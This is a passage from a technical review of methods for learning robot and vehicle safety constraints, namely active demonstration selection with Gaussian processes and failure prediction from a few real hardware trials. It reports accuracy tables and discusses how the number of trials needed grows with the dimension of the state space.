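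Expert corrections also record what the expert would do in states that the learned policy reaches. If the expert takes over and recovers, that is strong evidence that the state was safe, because some series of actions prevented a breach. A crash is weaker evidence that the state was unsafe, because a better driver might have avoided it. Fifty corrected drives of 200 steps each would give 10,000 labelled states, though consecutive states would again lie close together.

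### Asking for the most informative demonstration

*Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* by Qiu, Chiu and Chou (2025) presents a method for choosing where the next demonstration should start and end. Like Chou's earlier work, it assumes that the expert takes a locally shortest allowed path. Where that path bends against an invisible obstacle, the bend reveals a point on the obstacle's boundary and the direction the boundary faces there.

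The method fits these points with a *Gaussian process*, a model that gives a prediction and an uncertainty for every location. It draws several plausible obstacles from that model and finds the most uncertain point on each boundary. It then picks a start and a goal for which the best path would probably touch the boundary at that point. The expert demonstrates the path, and the cycle repeats.

The table shows the share of test locations that the model classified correctly after a three-iteration experiment. Qiu and colleagues compared their method with choosing starts and goals at random.

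| Simulated system | Test locations | Active choice | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unicycle, first obstacle | 2,500 | 99.96% | 97.88% |
| Unicycle, second obstacle | 2,500 | 100% | 99.12% |
| Unicycle, third obstacle | 2,500 | 99.56% | 94.92% |
| Quadcopter | 27,000 | 99.19% | 94.23% |

For the quadcopter, active choice cut the error from 5.8 to 0.8 per cent. Most of the errors with random choice lay near obstacle boundaries, where a safety filter needs accuracy. The quadcopter's state has 12 dimensions, but the unknown obstacle occupies only the three dimensions of physical space. The constraint for a seven-joint robot arm did involve all seven joint angles. Qiu and colleagues report better results there than with random choice, but they give no accuracy figure because it was too difficult to sample the seven-dimensional space well enough to measure accuracy.

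The method learns without recording any violations, which is an advantage on physical machines. But choosing uncertain places carries some risk, because the settings required an estimated probability of safety of only 55 per cent for most start and goal states, and 30 per cent for some. That is acceptable in a simulator, but with a real vehicle someone would have to check each request.

### Trials on the real machine

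Sometimes engineers can tolerate a few failures. In *Failure Prediction from Limited Hardware Demonstrations*, Parashar, Garg and colleagues (2024) start with a simulator and run a small number of real trials in conditions that it predicts are safe. They choose the first trials to spread across those conditions and to produce varied motion, such as a long path for a pushed block. After each later trial, they update the failure predictor, then test a condition that it still predicts is safe and that is far from earlier tests.

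This was tested on a robot arm pushing a T-shaped block and on a small racing car following a winding path. Each final test used 20 new runs on the real machine.

| | Real trials | Failures predicted, simulator only | Failures predicted, with real trials | Successes predicted, simulator only | Successes predicted, with real trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm | 20 | 11% | 89% | 91% | 82% |
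| Racing car | 30 | 36% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The arm's percentages imply nine failures among the 20 test runs. The simulator-based predictor missed eight of them, while the updated one missed only one but raised one more false alarm. The simulator did not model the limits of the arm's reach. For the car, it did not model sideways slip, which caused failures at much lower speeds than the simulator predicted. More simulated data would have repeated both errors.

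With 20 test runs per machine, the exact percentages are uncertain, but the improvements are too large to be due to chance. Parashar and colleagues did not compare their chosen real trials with randomly chosen ones, so the results are stronger evidence that real data helps than that their way of choosing it does.

The conditions also had only two dimensions: the block's starting coordinates for the arm, and path width and speed for the car. If each dimension is divided into ten bins, 20 trials can cover a fifth of the cells in two dimensions but only one in 50,000 in six dimensions.

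Concentrating trials on the boundary between safe and unsafe states reduces the number needed, but the boundary has only one dimension fewer than the state space. With ten bins per axis, the boundary in a $d$-dimensional space passes through roughly $10^{d-1}$ cells, or about 100,000 for six dimensions and $10^{14}$ for 15. Any further reduction has to come from structure in the problem. For two vehicles in relative coordinates, the boundary passes through a few hundred cells at most, which a planned series of drives could cover at that resolution.
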